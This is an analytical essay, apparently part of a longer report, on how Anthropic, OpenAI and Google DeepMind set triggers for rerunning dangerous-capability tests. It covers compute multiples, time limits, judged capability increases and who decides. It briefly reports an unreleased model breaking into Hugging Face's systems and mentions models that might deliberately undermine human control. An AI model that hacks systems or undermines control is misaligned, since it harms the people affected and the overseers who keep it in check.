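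total gain when the trigger is met = 4 × 1.85 ≈ 7.4

That is more than the sixfold buffer. On these estimates, a developer that relied on a pretraining measure alone could pass a test and then develop a dangerous model before the next test was due. The calendar rule guarded against this. At 35-fold a year, progress over three months comes to about 2.4-fold, well within the buffer. Over six months it comes to about 5.9-fold, which uses nearly all of the buffer.

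### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. It therefore used far more computation per question than earlier chatbots. Anthropic left o1 out of its benchmark tables the following month, saying that the model's "extensive pre-response computation time" made comparisons with typical models difficult.

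The same difficulty affects any trigger based on effective compute. Testers who infer the increase in effective compute from performance need a score for the new model, but a reasoning model's score depends on how long it is allowed to think. The same model might fall below a twofold or fourfold threshold with a short limit and well above it with a long one. If testers counted only pretraining compute, a reasoning model built on an existing pretrained model would show no increase.

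Anthropic's mathematics results show how much computation at the time of use can matter, even for models not specially trained to exploit it. Anthropic tested each model on AIME questions with one attempt per question, then with 64, taking the most common answer. With 64 attempts, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.7%, about the same as the upgraded version with one attempt. The extra computation made up for four months of model improvement without any change in the June model's training compute. Voting is a crude way to use computation, and training a model to reason at length, as OpenAI did with o1, is meant to use it more effectively.

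Besides its compute trigger, OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to catch any non-trivial change in capability. That promise could cover o1 no matter how anyone calculated the model's compute multiple. A developer whose only trigger was a compute multiple would have had no such fallback.

### The case for keeping numbers

Anthropic argued in May 2024 that deciding in advance which test results to treat as warnings helps staff resist "production pressures" to relax standards, even if the thresholds end up somewhat crude or arbitrary. The same reasoning applies to triggers. A team that wants to ship a model can persuade itself that a change is not significant more easily than it can argue that 94 days is less than three months. Anthropic was able to report a three-day lapse because its policy set a fixed interval instead of only requiring testing "regularly".

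Numerical triggers also let outsiders check a developer's decisions, provided that the developer publishes the measurements. Outsiders could easily verify dates but not Anthropic's compute determinations, because it published neither an effective-compute multiple for any of the four models nor enough detail to calculate one. They had to take "below 4x" on trust, just as they would have had to with "not significantly more capable". The October 2024 policy partly addressed this by committing Anthropic to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. A reviewer with access to internal records can check a fourfold rule more easily than a judgment about whether a model is significantly more capable.

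A fixed trigger binds a company only until the company rewrites it. Anthropic overran its three-month limit and then doubled it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the 2026 rewrite by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, although readers took it for a binding promise. But changing the number required board approval and left a public record. When a trigger is a phrase instead of a number, staff can apply it more loosely from one model to the next without changing the policy.

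## October 2024 to February 2026: Anthropic's "notably more capable" test

Anthropic's second policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept a compute multiple and a time limit but used them to define "notably more capable". Staff would give a model a "preliminary assessment" to find out whether it was notably more capable than the last model to go through a "comprehensive assessment". If it was, it needed a comprehensive assessment too; otherwise, the policy required no further testing.

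Anthropic left this rule unchanged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025). The rule applied until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and tied its main comparison between models to public risk reporting instead.

### The two conditions

A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions. The first was that it was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defined as "4x or more in Effective Compute". The second was that "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated".

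Anthropic explained in footnotes how it would measure each one. It defined effective compute by performance, as described earlier, and planned to track it during pretraining.

Under the main text, staff could run automated tests on a finished model, but the footnote defines the fourfold increase in effective compute in terms of a pretrained one. A reasoning model built on an existing pretrained model could therefore do far better on the tests without any increase under the footnote's definition. Anthropic wrote that "notably more performant" meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, so the footnote probably governed, and such a model would have required new evaluations only once the calendar condition was met.

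Anthropic measured that condition in calendar time because it had no metric for better elicitation. The condition would therefore be met after six months even if elicitation had not improved, and a technique that greatly improved a model's capabilities within a week would not bring the date forward.

Anthropic did not specify whether the six months ran from the start or the end of the previous comprehensive assessment. Read literally, the condition would also have made every existing model "notably more capable" after six months, including old models much weaker than the last one assessed. Anthropic presumably did not intend to fully test all of them, since it provided for preliminary assessments of new and existing models "as needed".

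### What six months could hide

One of the policy's footnotes linked to a survey of the kinds of improvement that the calendar condition was meant to cover. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the benefit of each technique into a "compute-equivalent gain". They took a model's score with the technique, estimated how much training compute a model would need to reach that score without it, and divided by the compute actually used:

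compute-equivalent gain = compute needed without the technique ÷ compute actually used

This is very close to Anthropic's definition of effective compute, except that it applies to improvements made after training. Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and required no training, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine had a gain above 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, and used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

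If Anthropic had counted such gains toward its compute condition, one good technique could have met it. But the survey shows that the gains would have been hard to measure. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was worth a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute on tests of instruction-following and nothing on many other language benchmarks, so the result depends almost entirely on which test is used. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and didn't know how large the gain would be from combining several techniques. A date avoids these problems but doesn't account for how much has changed.

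Anthropic had doubled the interval from three months to six so that teams could test more thoroughly instead of more often. It had informally estimated that improvements after training amount to a threefold gain per year, which comes to 1.3-fold over three months and 1.7-fold over six. That is a modest increase to accept for better tests, but these figures are averages, and the survey suggests that this kind of progress comes in jumps. A valuable technique that appeared just after an assessment could now go unexamined for twice as long.

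### Measuring from the last assessed model

Suppose that Anthropic gives model A a comprehensive assessment and then releases a series of models, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. Compared with the previous release, every new model scores 3x, so none of them ever meets the fourfold condition. Anthropic's rule compared each one with the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment:

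| Model | Effective compute (A = 1) | Multiple of last release | Multiple of last assessed model | Comprehensive assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | – | – | yes |
| B | 3 | 3x | – (A): 3x | no |
| C | 9 | 3x | (A): 9x | yes |
| D | 27 | 3x | (C): 3x | no |
| E | 81 | 3x | (C): 9x | yes |

Model B does not trigger new evaluations, but its gain still counts toward model C's, because C is also compared with model A. C has nine times the effective compute of A, which is well above the threshold, so it triggers new evaluations and becomes the new comparison model. Compared with C, model D does not trigger new evaluations, but model E does.

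The rule doesn't guarantee a test at a fourfold increase, however. In this example, the tests come at ninefold intervals because effective compute rises in large steps from one model to the next. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to test model C partway through training, when it passed four times A's level. The new trigger had no such explicit requirement, although staff tracking effective compute during pretraining could have anticipated when the model would pass that level.

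The calendar condition can change which models get tested. Suppose Anthropic finishes assessing model A in January, releases B in May and plans to release C in September, and each model has three times the effective compute of the one before. Six months are up in July, when B is the most capable model available. If Anthropic assesses B then, C has only three times the effective compute of the last assessed model and can be released in September without a comprehensive assessment. This is defensible, because testers have already assessed B, which is much closer to C than A is. But it means that whether a ninefold increase over A leads to a test of C depends on when the models come out.

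The baseline was also the last model assessed, which might not be the most capable one. If Anthropic had assessed a large model and then a small one, the small one would have become the baseline. That would make the compute condition more cautious, since a weaker baseline is easier to exceed by a factor of four. But it could make the calendar condition less cautious, because assessing the small model could restart the clock while the methods for getting more out of the large one kept improving.

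### The Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion

The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither condition. Only this power allowed a sudden advance in elicitation to trigger an assessment before the six months were up. As written, the policy did not let the officer excuse a model that met either condition.

In practice the officer's discretion went further, because the officer's duties included "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next version. These provisions covered much of what the trigger left open, such as when the six months began. The officer could not waive the fourfold rule but could have a say in how staff calculated the multiple.

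*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, replacing Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Kaplan therefore decided whether a model needed a month of testing while also being one of the executives responsible for the company's research. The policy offered some protection against a bad decision, since staff could report suspected violations anonymously, and reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct could go to the board. But while a comprehensive assessment had to end in a written Capability Report, the policy required no equivalent record when a preliminary assessment found nothing notable.

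### What a comprehensive assessment had to show

Once a model met the trigger, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". By "widely accessible", Anthropic meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. The finding therefore had to hold for some time after the tests. Anthropic wanted a safety margin in case someone altered the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or stole it and improved it in the following months. It acknowledged that the effects of such future changes were very difficult to estimate.

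The case had four parts:

- **Threat models.** Staff had to identify the likeliest and most consequential routes to catastrophe, including who might attack, how, and which missing abilities in the model stood in the way. They also had to argue that they had not left out any route that carried substantial risk.
- **Tests.** The results had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Staff had to explain the results and check that a low score reflected the model's abilities and not a badly designed test.
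- **Elicitation.** Testers had to assume that attackers might get around the model's refusals or steal its weights, so they had to use versions without the safety training that could hide its abilities. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.
- **Forecasts.** Staff had to estimate informally how far widely available elicitation techniques would improve, and how the model would do on the same tasks by the time the next round began.

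The thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and automated AI research. Anthropic could rule out the AI research threshold by showing that a model failed a much easier test, which was to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. These versions had no threshold for cyberattacks, so a comprehensive assessment did not have to rule them out, but Anthropic promised to keep studying them, with tests before or after release.

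Version 2.1 kept the same trigger but gave assessors more thresholds to rule out. It added a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help state programmes that have their own experts, and split the AI research threshold into two levels.

The policy no longer set a fixed pass mark. The critic quoted in the previous section had complained that "practically nothing is predefined". In the discussion under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another commenter pointed out that the first policy never fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive could only approve or reject a case that a model was safe, not declare it safe without one. The critic accepted both points but still thought the new policy weaker, because the old one had at least tried to make its conditions depend on particular results, such as passing half of a set of tasks. The critic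 also doubted that Anthropic could explain why its tests came out as they did, since for most such tests this was still an open scientific question.

The new standard was demanding in one respect, because a model counted as having crossed a threshold whenever Anthropic couldn't show otherwise. The company expected that this might happen for a substantial period with models not demonstrably close to a threshold.

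Uncertainty counted against a model in the comprehensive assessment, but not in the preliminary assessment that decided whether a model needed it. A model went without full testing unless staff found that it had met one of the conditions. If their estimates of the increase in effective compute fell both above and below fourfold, Anthropic had no rule requiring them to assume the higher figure.

### The dispute over "routinely"

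Anthropic promised to "routinely test models" and to begin with preliminary assessments, but it didn't say how often. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), who compared AI companies' safety commitments, called "routinely" problematic. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to run an evaluation every three months. Under the new policy, a model became eligible for a comprehensive assessment after six months, but only a preliminary assessment, which had no deadline, would establish that it was eligible. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to promise directly to do a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

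A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the update, replied that this made no sense. The employee read the policy as already containing the promise Stein-Perlman was asking for.

Stein-Perlman answered with an example. Suppose "routinely" means at least once every two months. Staff do a preliminary assessment five and a half months after the last comprehensive one and find that the model isn't due for another comprehensive assessment. They check again two months later, at seven and a half months, and only then begin the full tests. They have followed the policy, but more than six months have passed.

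On the yearly growth estimate in the previous section, the extra six weeks would raise the total gain since the last assessment from about 5.9-fold to 9.2-fold. The same gap affects the compute condition, since a model can pass the fourfold threshold the day after a preliminary assessment and stay above it until the next one.

Another commenter thought the change was meant to specify when testing starts. The old policy had seemed to require each round to finish within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take, and this had presumably led to the three-day overrun. The commenter found the new approach reasonable and assumed Anthropic meant to start testing at the six-month mark. In that case, though, Anthropic couldn't strictly claim to complete an assessment every six months. If the six months ran from the end of the previous round, and the next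 round took the month Anthropic hoped for, results would arrive about seven months apart.

Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely intended to wait no more than six months. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was the difficulty of stating plainly, when comparing companies, what Anthropic had committed to, rather than a worry that it would test too rarely. Stein-Perlman also wanted a policy strict enough to be sufficient if other developers adopted it, and Anthropic's good intentions don't help with that.

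Stein-Perlman was right about the wording, because the policy set no maximum interval between assessments. The employee's reply is still evidence about practice. Someone who had helped to prepare the policy believed that it required an assessment every six months, so staff were more likely to have acted as though it did. The reply also suggests that the gap was a drafting accident that Anthropic could have fixed with one sentence. Stein-Perlman invited the company to make the promise explicit, but versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept "routinely" and added no date.

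Stein-Perlman's broader concern was that the six-month interval seemed fine for the models of 2024 but might not stay that way. As models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, Stein-Perlman thought it would become uncomfortable to rely on tests of an earlier model instead of testing the final version of each new one before release. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that testing every final version would be costly, delay releases and give companies a reason to rush their tests. Anthropic had lengthened the interval to avoid rushed testing.

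Anthropic's change log mentioned the longer interval and the reason for it, but not that the checks leading to a comprehensive assessment had no schedule. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the first two versions of the policy commitment by commitment and counted 79 material changes, 47 of which weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Anthropic's published account clearly identified 35 of the 79, referred only vaguely to another 32 and did not mention 12. Zhu found that most other developers' accounts left out a larger share of their changes. The exact counts depend on many fine judgments, and AI models did much of the coding, which no second human checked independently.

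## OpenAI from April 2025: a list of covered systems in place of a compute multiple

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. The new version lists the kinds of release and update that need dangerous-capability tests, and an internal committee decides unclear cases. It has no compute multiple or time limit. According to OpenAI, the reasoning model o3 was the first launch under the new rules.

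### What the framework covers

Version 2 applies to "any new or updated deployment" with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses that threshold's risks. In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI staff describe how severe harm could occur, what protections are in place, how well they work and how much risk remains. Each risk area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes known ways of causing severe harm much easier, for instance by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon, and "Critical" if it creates unprecedented ways of causing such harm.

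Version 2 bases new evaluations on whether a deployment could bring a risk that OpenAI hasn't yet dealt with, rather than on how much a model has changed, as the beta's compute rule did. This criterion is closer to what people worry about, and it covers a model just below a threshold, which a trigger based on the amount of change can miss.

Someone has to judge whether a model could plausibly reach a threshold before running the tests that would show whether it does. Anthropic's policy at the time provided a preliminary assessment for this purpose. OpenAI described no such step, so its staff presumably rely on forecasts, ordinary benchmarks and chance observations. In practice, much depends on the four examples of covered deployments that OpenAI listed under the rule.

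The simplest example on the list is every frontier model "that we plan to deploy externally", such as o1 or o3. A new frontier model needs testing even if it barely improves on the last one, so nobody has to choose a comparison model or measure the difference. But OpenAI did not define "frontier model", so people could disagree about whether smaller and cheaper models count. The example also excludes models that OpenAI does not plan to deploy externally.

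Read literally, this example is broader than the rule it illustrates. Suppose OpenAI already has a Safeguards Report for High biological risk, and its next model will clearly reach High again but not approach any other threshold. The model is a frontier model planned for release, so the example covers it even though it poses no unaddressed risk. OpenAI seems to follow the example in such cases, since *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of version 2, promised to keep publishing test results "with each frontier model release".

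Agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are covered if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". This includes significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. Staff do need to make a comparison here, but OpenAI did not specify whether the frontier means its own best system or the industry's. The frontier also advances with every new system, so a series of modest improvements might never include a substantial one. The same problem arises when a developer compares each release only with its predecessor.

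The framework also covers a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" if the change makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. None of these requires changing the model. If OpenAI published the weights of a model it had offered only through its own service, anyone could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and tests done with OpenAI's controls in place would no longer reflect the risk. OpenAI would then have to test the model under the new level of access, for example by fine-tuning it as an attacker might.

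The last example is "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a new model, usually smaller, trained on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI says in a footnote that if a model did not cross a High threshold, its distilled, fine-tuned or quantized versions will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Quantized versions store the model's weights less precisely so that they take less computing power to run.

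This is a sensible default for compressed copies, which are rarely more capable than the original, but it is less convincing for fine-tuning, which can add a lot of capability. Because the example includes the word "unexpectedly", it would not literally apply to an update that OpenAI expected to bring a large gain, although the general rule still might. And if an update doesn't need tests unless it shows a surprising gain, OpenAI must have some other way of noticing the gain. OpenAI also did not state whether to compare an update with the previous version or with the last version that went through the tests, so small gains could accumulate unnoticed.

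### What changed from the beta

The beta committed OpenAI to catching any non-trivial change in capability and set a compute multiple that would always trigger new evaluations. Version 2 replaces both with a list of specific situations that require evaluation.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | any "non-trivial capability change" | a plausible chance of reaching a threshold with unaddressed risks |
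| Compute | more than a doubling of effective compute | no rule |
| New methods | "major algorithmic breakthrough" | no rule |
| New frontier model for release | no separate rule | always covered |
| Same model, new conditions | no separate rule | covered if an earlier report no longer applies |
| Tests during training | promised | at a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts suggest a severe risk |
| Regular reporting | monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and board | a report for each covered model |
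| Unclear cases | no named decision-maker for the trigger | Safety Advisory Group |

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a frontier model with 1.9 times the effective compute of the last one. Version 2 requires tests, but the beta's doubling rule would not have. If OpenAI instead gives an existing model a web browser and access to a laboratory's ordering system, the model's training compute does not change, but version 2 may still require tests. In both cases, only the beta's broader promise could have required tests under the earlier framework.

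Suppose OpenAI is training a model with eight times the effective compute of its predecessor and has not decided whether to release it. Under the beta, it would have had to test the model at two, four and eight times the old level. Under version 2, it has to test a checkpoint only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The new rule is therefore stricter about releases but looser about training. If the forecasts miss a severe risk, version 2 does not require tests during training, whereas the beta required them at each doubling regardless of what anyone expected to find.

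Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had tested at every doubling, so they lost less than it might seem when the doubling rule ended. They can at least see when OpenAI releases a frontier model and look for the results. OpenAI's change log for version 2 lists twelve key changes but omits the end of the doubling rule.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had objected to the word "routinely" in Anthropic's policy, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version had a more sensible structure than the beta and clearer thinking about how tests and protections fit together. Stein-Perlman's main objection was that OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Stein-Perlman was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks.

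Setting a threshold too high matters more for testing under version 2 than it would have under the beta. Version 2 covers deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold, so one set too high can exempt a system from tests as well as safeguards. Under the beta, a doubling of compute would have called for tests regardless of where the thresholds were set. Version 2 reduces this problem by guaranteeing coverage of frontier models planned for release, but it doesn't guarantee coverage of internal agents or incremental updates.

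### Automated tests first, experts second

OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models "more frequently and sometimes without major new training runs". To keep up with these improvements, it built a growing set of automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, and kept the slower, expert-led Deep Dives to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

This is a good reason to add a trigger that works without new training. It does less to justify removing the trigger for large training runs, and OpenAI did not give it as a reason for the removal. The company could have used both triggers, as Anthropic did when it kept a compute multiple alongside a time limit.

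A better argument for dropping the multiple, which OpenAI did not spell out, is that it can run automated tests on every covered model. Requiring a minimum amount of change limits how often a developer has to run resource-intensive tests, and OpenAI has less need to limit automated ones. It still has to limit Deep Dives, which take weeks of expert work, so it now has to decide how much change justifies one after the automated tests rather than at the trigger.

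At that step, staff compare the results with "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. They then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. If any score is above its indicative threshold, the group can accept that the model has crossed the capability threshold and move on to safeguards, or it can ask for a Deep Dive.

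No score automatically triggers a Deep Dive. OpenAI says one is appropriate when the group "needs additional evidence in order to make a recommendation". The group keeps this discretion even when automated tests indicate that a model may have reached Critical or be close to it.

This flexibility seems fine when a model scores high. OpenAI can save time by assuming the model has crossed the threshold and applying the safeguards, and a Deep Dive would mostly show that the model didn't need them. A misleadingly low score is more dangerous. Automated tests measure proxies, such as answers to questions about laboratory work, and a model might do badly on the proxy but well at the real task. If the tests catch nine in ten models that have crossed a threshold, the tenth gets a Deep Dive only when the advisory group has some other reason to be suspicious.

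OpenAI's remedy is "periodic deeper dives" to validate the automated tests, but it did not say how often these would happen. A rule requiring a Deep Dive for, say, every third frontier model, whatever its scores, would have checked the tests regularly. The group can also weigh all the available evidence, including doubts about a test's method, and does not have to accept a low score, which gives some partial protection.

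Automated tests can also become too easy to measure a model's full capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws, though some of the answers may have leaked into its training data. OpenAI built a newer version of the test and had experts assess the model against a well-defended browser and operating system before concluding that Astra had reached Critical.

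### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It also reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and recommends whether to release the model.

The group can decide whether an update is covered, but the staff working on the update have to refer it only if the case is ambiguous. If they think that the update plainly falls outside the rule, the group may never hear of it. OpenAI promised to document the group's decisions and the reports it receives, but not the decisions that staff make without it. Employees can report suspected violations, but this helps only if someone notices that a test is missing.

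The group is not independent of the people who want to release the model. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and it can act without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

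The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and can demand information and review leadership's decisions, which the board can reverse. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quoted court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. This is evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is shown. But because it reviews planned releases, it is better placed to catch a badly tested model than an update that nobody sent for testing.

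The beta assigned regular testing and monthly reports to a Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times reported OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026, and that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Version 2 assigns decisions to the advisory group but does not name a team to run the tests, so it does not specify who would do this work if the Preparedness team were gone.

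### The version OpenAI promised in August 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework so that it would bring safeguards together across training and deployment. An unreleased model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra was showing signs of Critical cyber capability.

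Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was already rewriting the document and that most of it dated to 2023. The testing rule is newer, because OpenAI replaced the earlier one in April 2025. OpenAI gave no publication date for the rewrite and no draft wording for a new trigger.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not commit to doing so. OpenAI had still not made the update when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, and it used version 2's definition almost word for word.

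OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 rule still stands. Two later documents suggest what might change. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this and related practices into formal rules.

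On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, but the report does not describe the group's review as compulsory.

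Such a review depends on where a model will be used, so staff don't have to measure how much it has improved. But a model can become much more capable without leaving the research stage. Requiring documentation before each frontier training run continues would cover part of that gap and restore some of the scrutiny during training that OpenAI gave up when it dropped the doubling rule. OpenAI would still decide which runs count as "frontier", a word that version 2 also left undefined.

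## Google DeepMind from February 2025: from fixed intervals to judged increases in capability

Google DeepMind dropped both its fixed triggers, the sixfold increase in effective compute and the three months of fine-tuning progress, in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It published that version on 4 February 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI ended its doubling rule. Google wrote that it instead intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that could show "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models".

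"Regularly" could mean every month or every year. "Exceptional" seems to exclude ordinary progress, so a series of steadily better models might never meet that condition. Their testing would then depend entirely on what Google meant by "regularly".

Google gave no reason for dropping the fixed intervals, although its footnotes explained other changes, such as why it no longer treated autonomy as a separate risk. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced the new version and listed key changes to security, deployment safeguards and the handling of models that might deliberately undermine human control, but it did not mention the intervals. One plausible motive is that effective compute is difficult to measure, especially for reasoning models, but that is a guess.

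It is also hard to tell how much changed in practice. The intervals were only an aim, and Google DeepMind removed them at about the time it had hoped to have them working. It reported using the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0 but did not say whether it had kept to the intervals.

Version 2.0 still referred to a safety buffer but no longer gave its size. In a footnote to version 1.0, Google had described tests that would flag a model before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability level.

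### Versions 3.0 and 3.1

On 22 September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's framework replaced "regularly" with specific events that trigger a risk assessment. Google assesses the risks of each new frontier model for its first release outside the company. It assesses a later version if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This duty lasts until Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

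Google also explained that a material change in capabilities might alter the model's risks or undermine the earlier argument that those risks were acceptable. In version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026, Google turned that explanation into a second condition. A later version of a model now needs a full assessment only if it has improved materially and Google believes the improvement could undermine the earlier argument.

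| Version | What calls for new tests | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | sixfold effective compute; three months of fine-tuning progress | not stated |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "regularly"; an "exceptional increase in capabilities" | "previous models" |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | first external release; later, new capabilities or a "material increase in performance" | not stated |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | first external release; later, a material increase that could also undermine the case for accepting the risk | last checkpoint to have a full assessment |

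The second condition makes sense for an update that greatly improves translation, which is a material increase in performance but probably doesn't affect whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Version 3.0, read literally, required a further assessment of such an update, although Google allowed staff to skip any step where the earlier work was "still appropriate". Version 3.1 lets them skip the whole assessment. The drawback is that Google can now find a material improvement and still skip the full tests because it believes its earlier conclusion holds.

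Version 3.1 also defines when a model is new. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". A frontier model built on a new foundational run therefore gets a full assessment before general release, however small the improvement. A reasoning model built on an existing base would probably count as a later version, even if the extra training made it far more capable. Whether it was assessed would then depend on the judgment about material change. The word "primarily" will become harder to apply as developers put more of their compute into post-training.

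### Early warning evaluations and alert thresholds

Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. At these levels, a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google's testing process is meant to raise an alarm before a model gets there:

1. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, and define the critical level as the minimum set of abilities it would need.
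2. They choose "early warning evaluations" that measure those abilities. For cyberattacks, these include hard security challenges pitched at an experienced professional.
3. They set an alert threshold far enough below the critical level to cover progress until the next assessment.
4. They run the tests, giving the model suitable scaffolding and computing time so that the results reflect what people are likely to build with it.
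5. If the model reaches the alert threshold, experts examine how close it is to the critical level, and Google draws up a response plan.

The alarm can be fairly crude because experts follow it up. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) recorded that the model set off the cyber alarm by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. But the report concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, because it solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish.

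Most response plans centre on safeguards. Version 3.1 also allows Google to move the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable. That makes sense when a test has become too easy, because an alert that every new model triggers no longer distinguishes between them. But moving the threshold also reduces the margin between the alert and the critical level.

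In version 2.0, Google wrote that a response plan might pause deployment or further development if the available safeguards were not enough. Version 3.0 omits that sentence. However, Google still cannot release a model at a critical level for misuse to outside users until a governance body approves a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

For AI research, Google may base its alert threshold on evidence of how much its own models are speeding up its work, instead of on test scores. It reasons that outsiders might try harder than Google's testers to get dangerous biological help from a model, but are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does.

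The alert threshold works only if it fits the trigger. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on a cyber test, and that staff dismiss any gain of less than 15 points as immaterial. The alert threshold can then be no higher than 65:

highest safe alert threshold = critical level − largest gain that staff would dismiss = 80 − 15 = 65

A model that scores 64 does not set off the alarm. An update that adds 14 points does not meet the trigger for new evaluations, and it leaves the model at 78, still below the critical level. But if staff dismissed a gain of 20 points, an update could take the model to 84 without a full assessment.

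Version 1.0 tied the margin between alert thresholds and critical levels to the same figures as the largest capability gain that would not trigger new evaluations. Google now has to judge both, and it has published neither. Its glossary describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, which suggests a small margin. Google also has not specified how fast progress would have to be before it moved the thresholds or tested more often.

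### What "material" leaves open

Under the second condition in version 3.1, an improvement matters if it could change Google's conclusion about risk. This is much like accounting, where a fact is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. The condition is a better standard than a percentage alone, because a two-point gain may be important just below a threshold and trivial far from it.

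Staff have to apply the standard before they have the full results. Google's glossary gives the example of a new version reaching a critical level that the previous one had not reached, which is what the full assessment is meant to establish. An improvement that large is also an easy case. Google gives no example of the smallest improvement that would count, and no rule for what to do when staff are unsure.

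The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a specialised skill can improve a great deal without much effect on an average of general capability tests. Under version 3.0, staff looked for material changes using tests of general capability, coding, reasoning, languages, efficiency and behaviour. Version 3.1 refers to performance on "general capability benchmarks", along with the model's origin, size and the types of input and output it handles.

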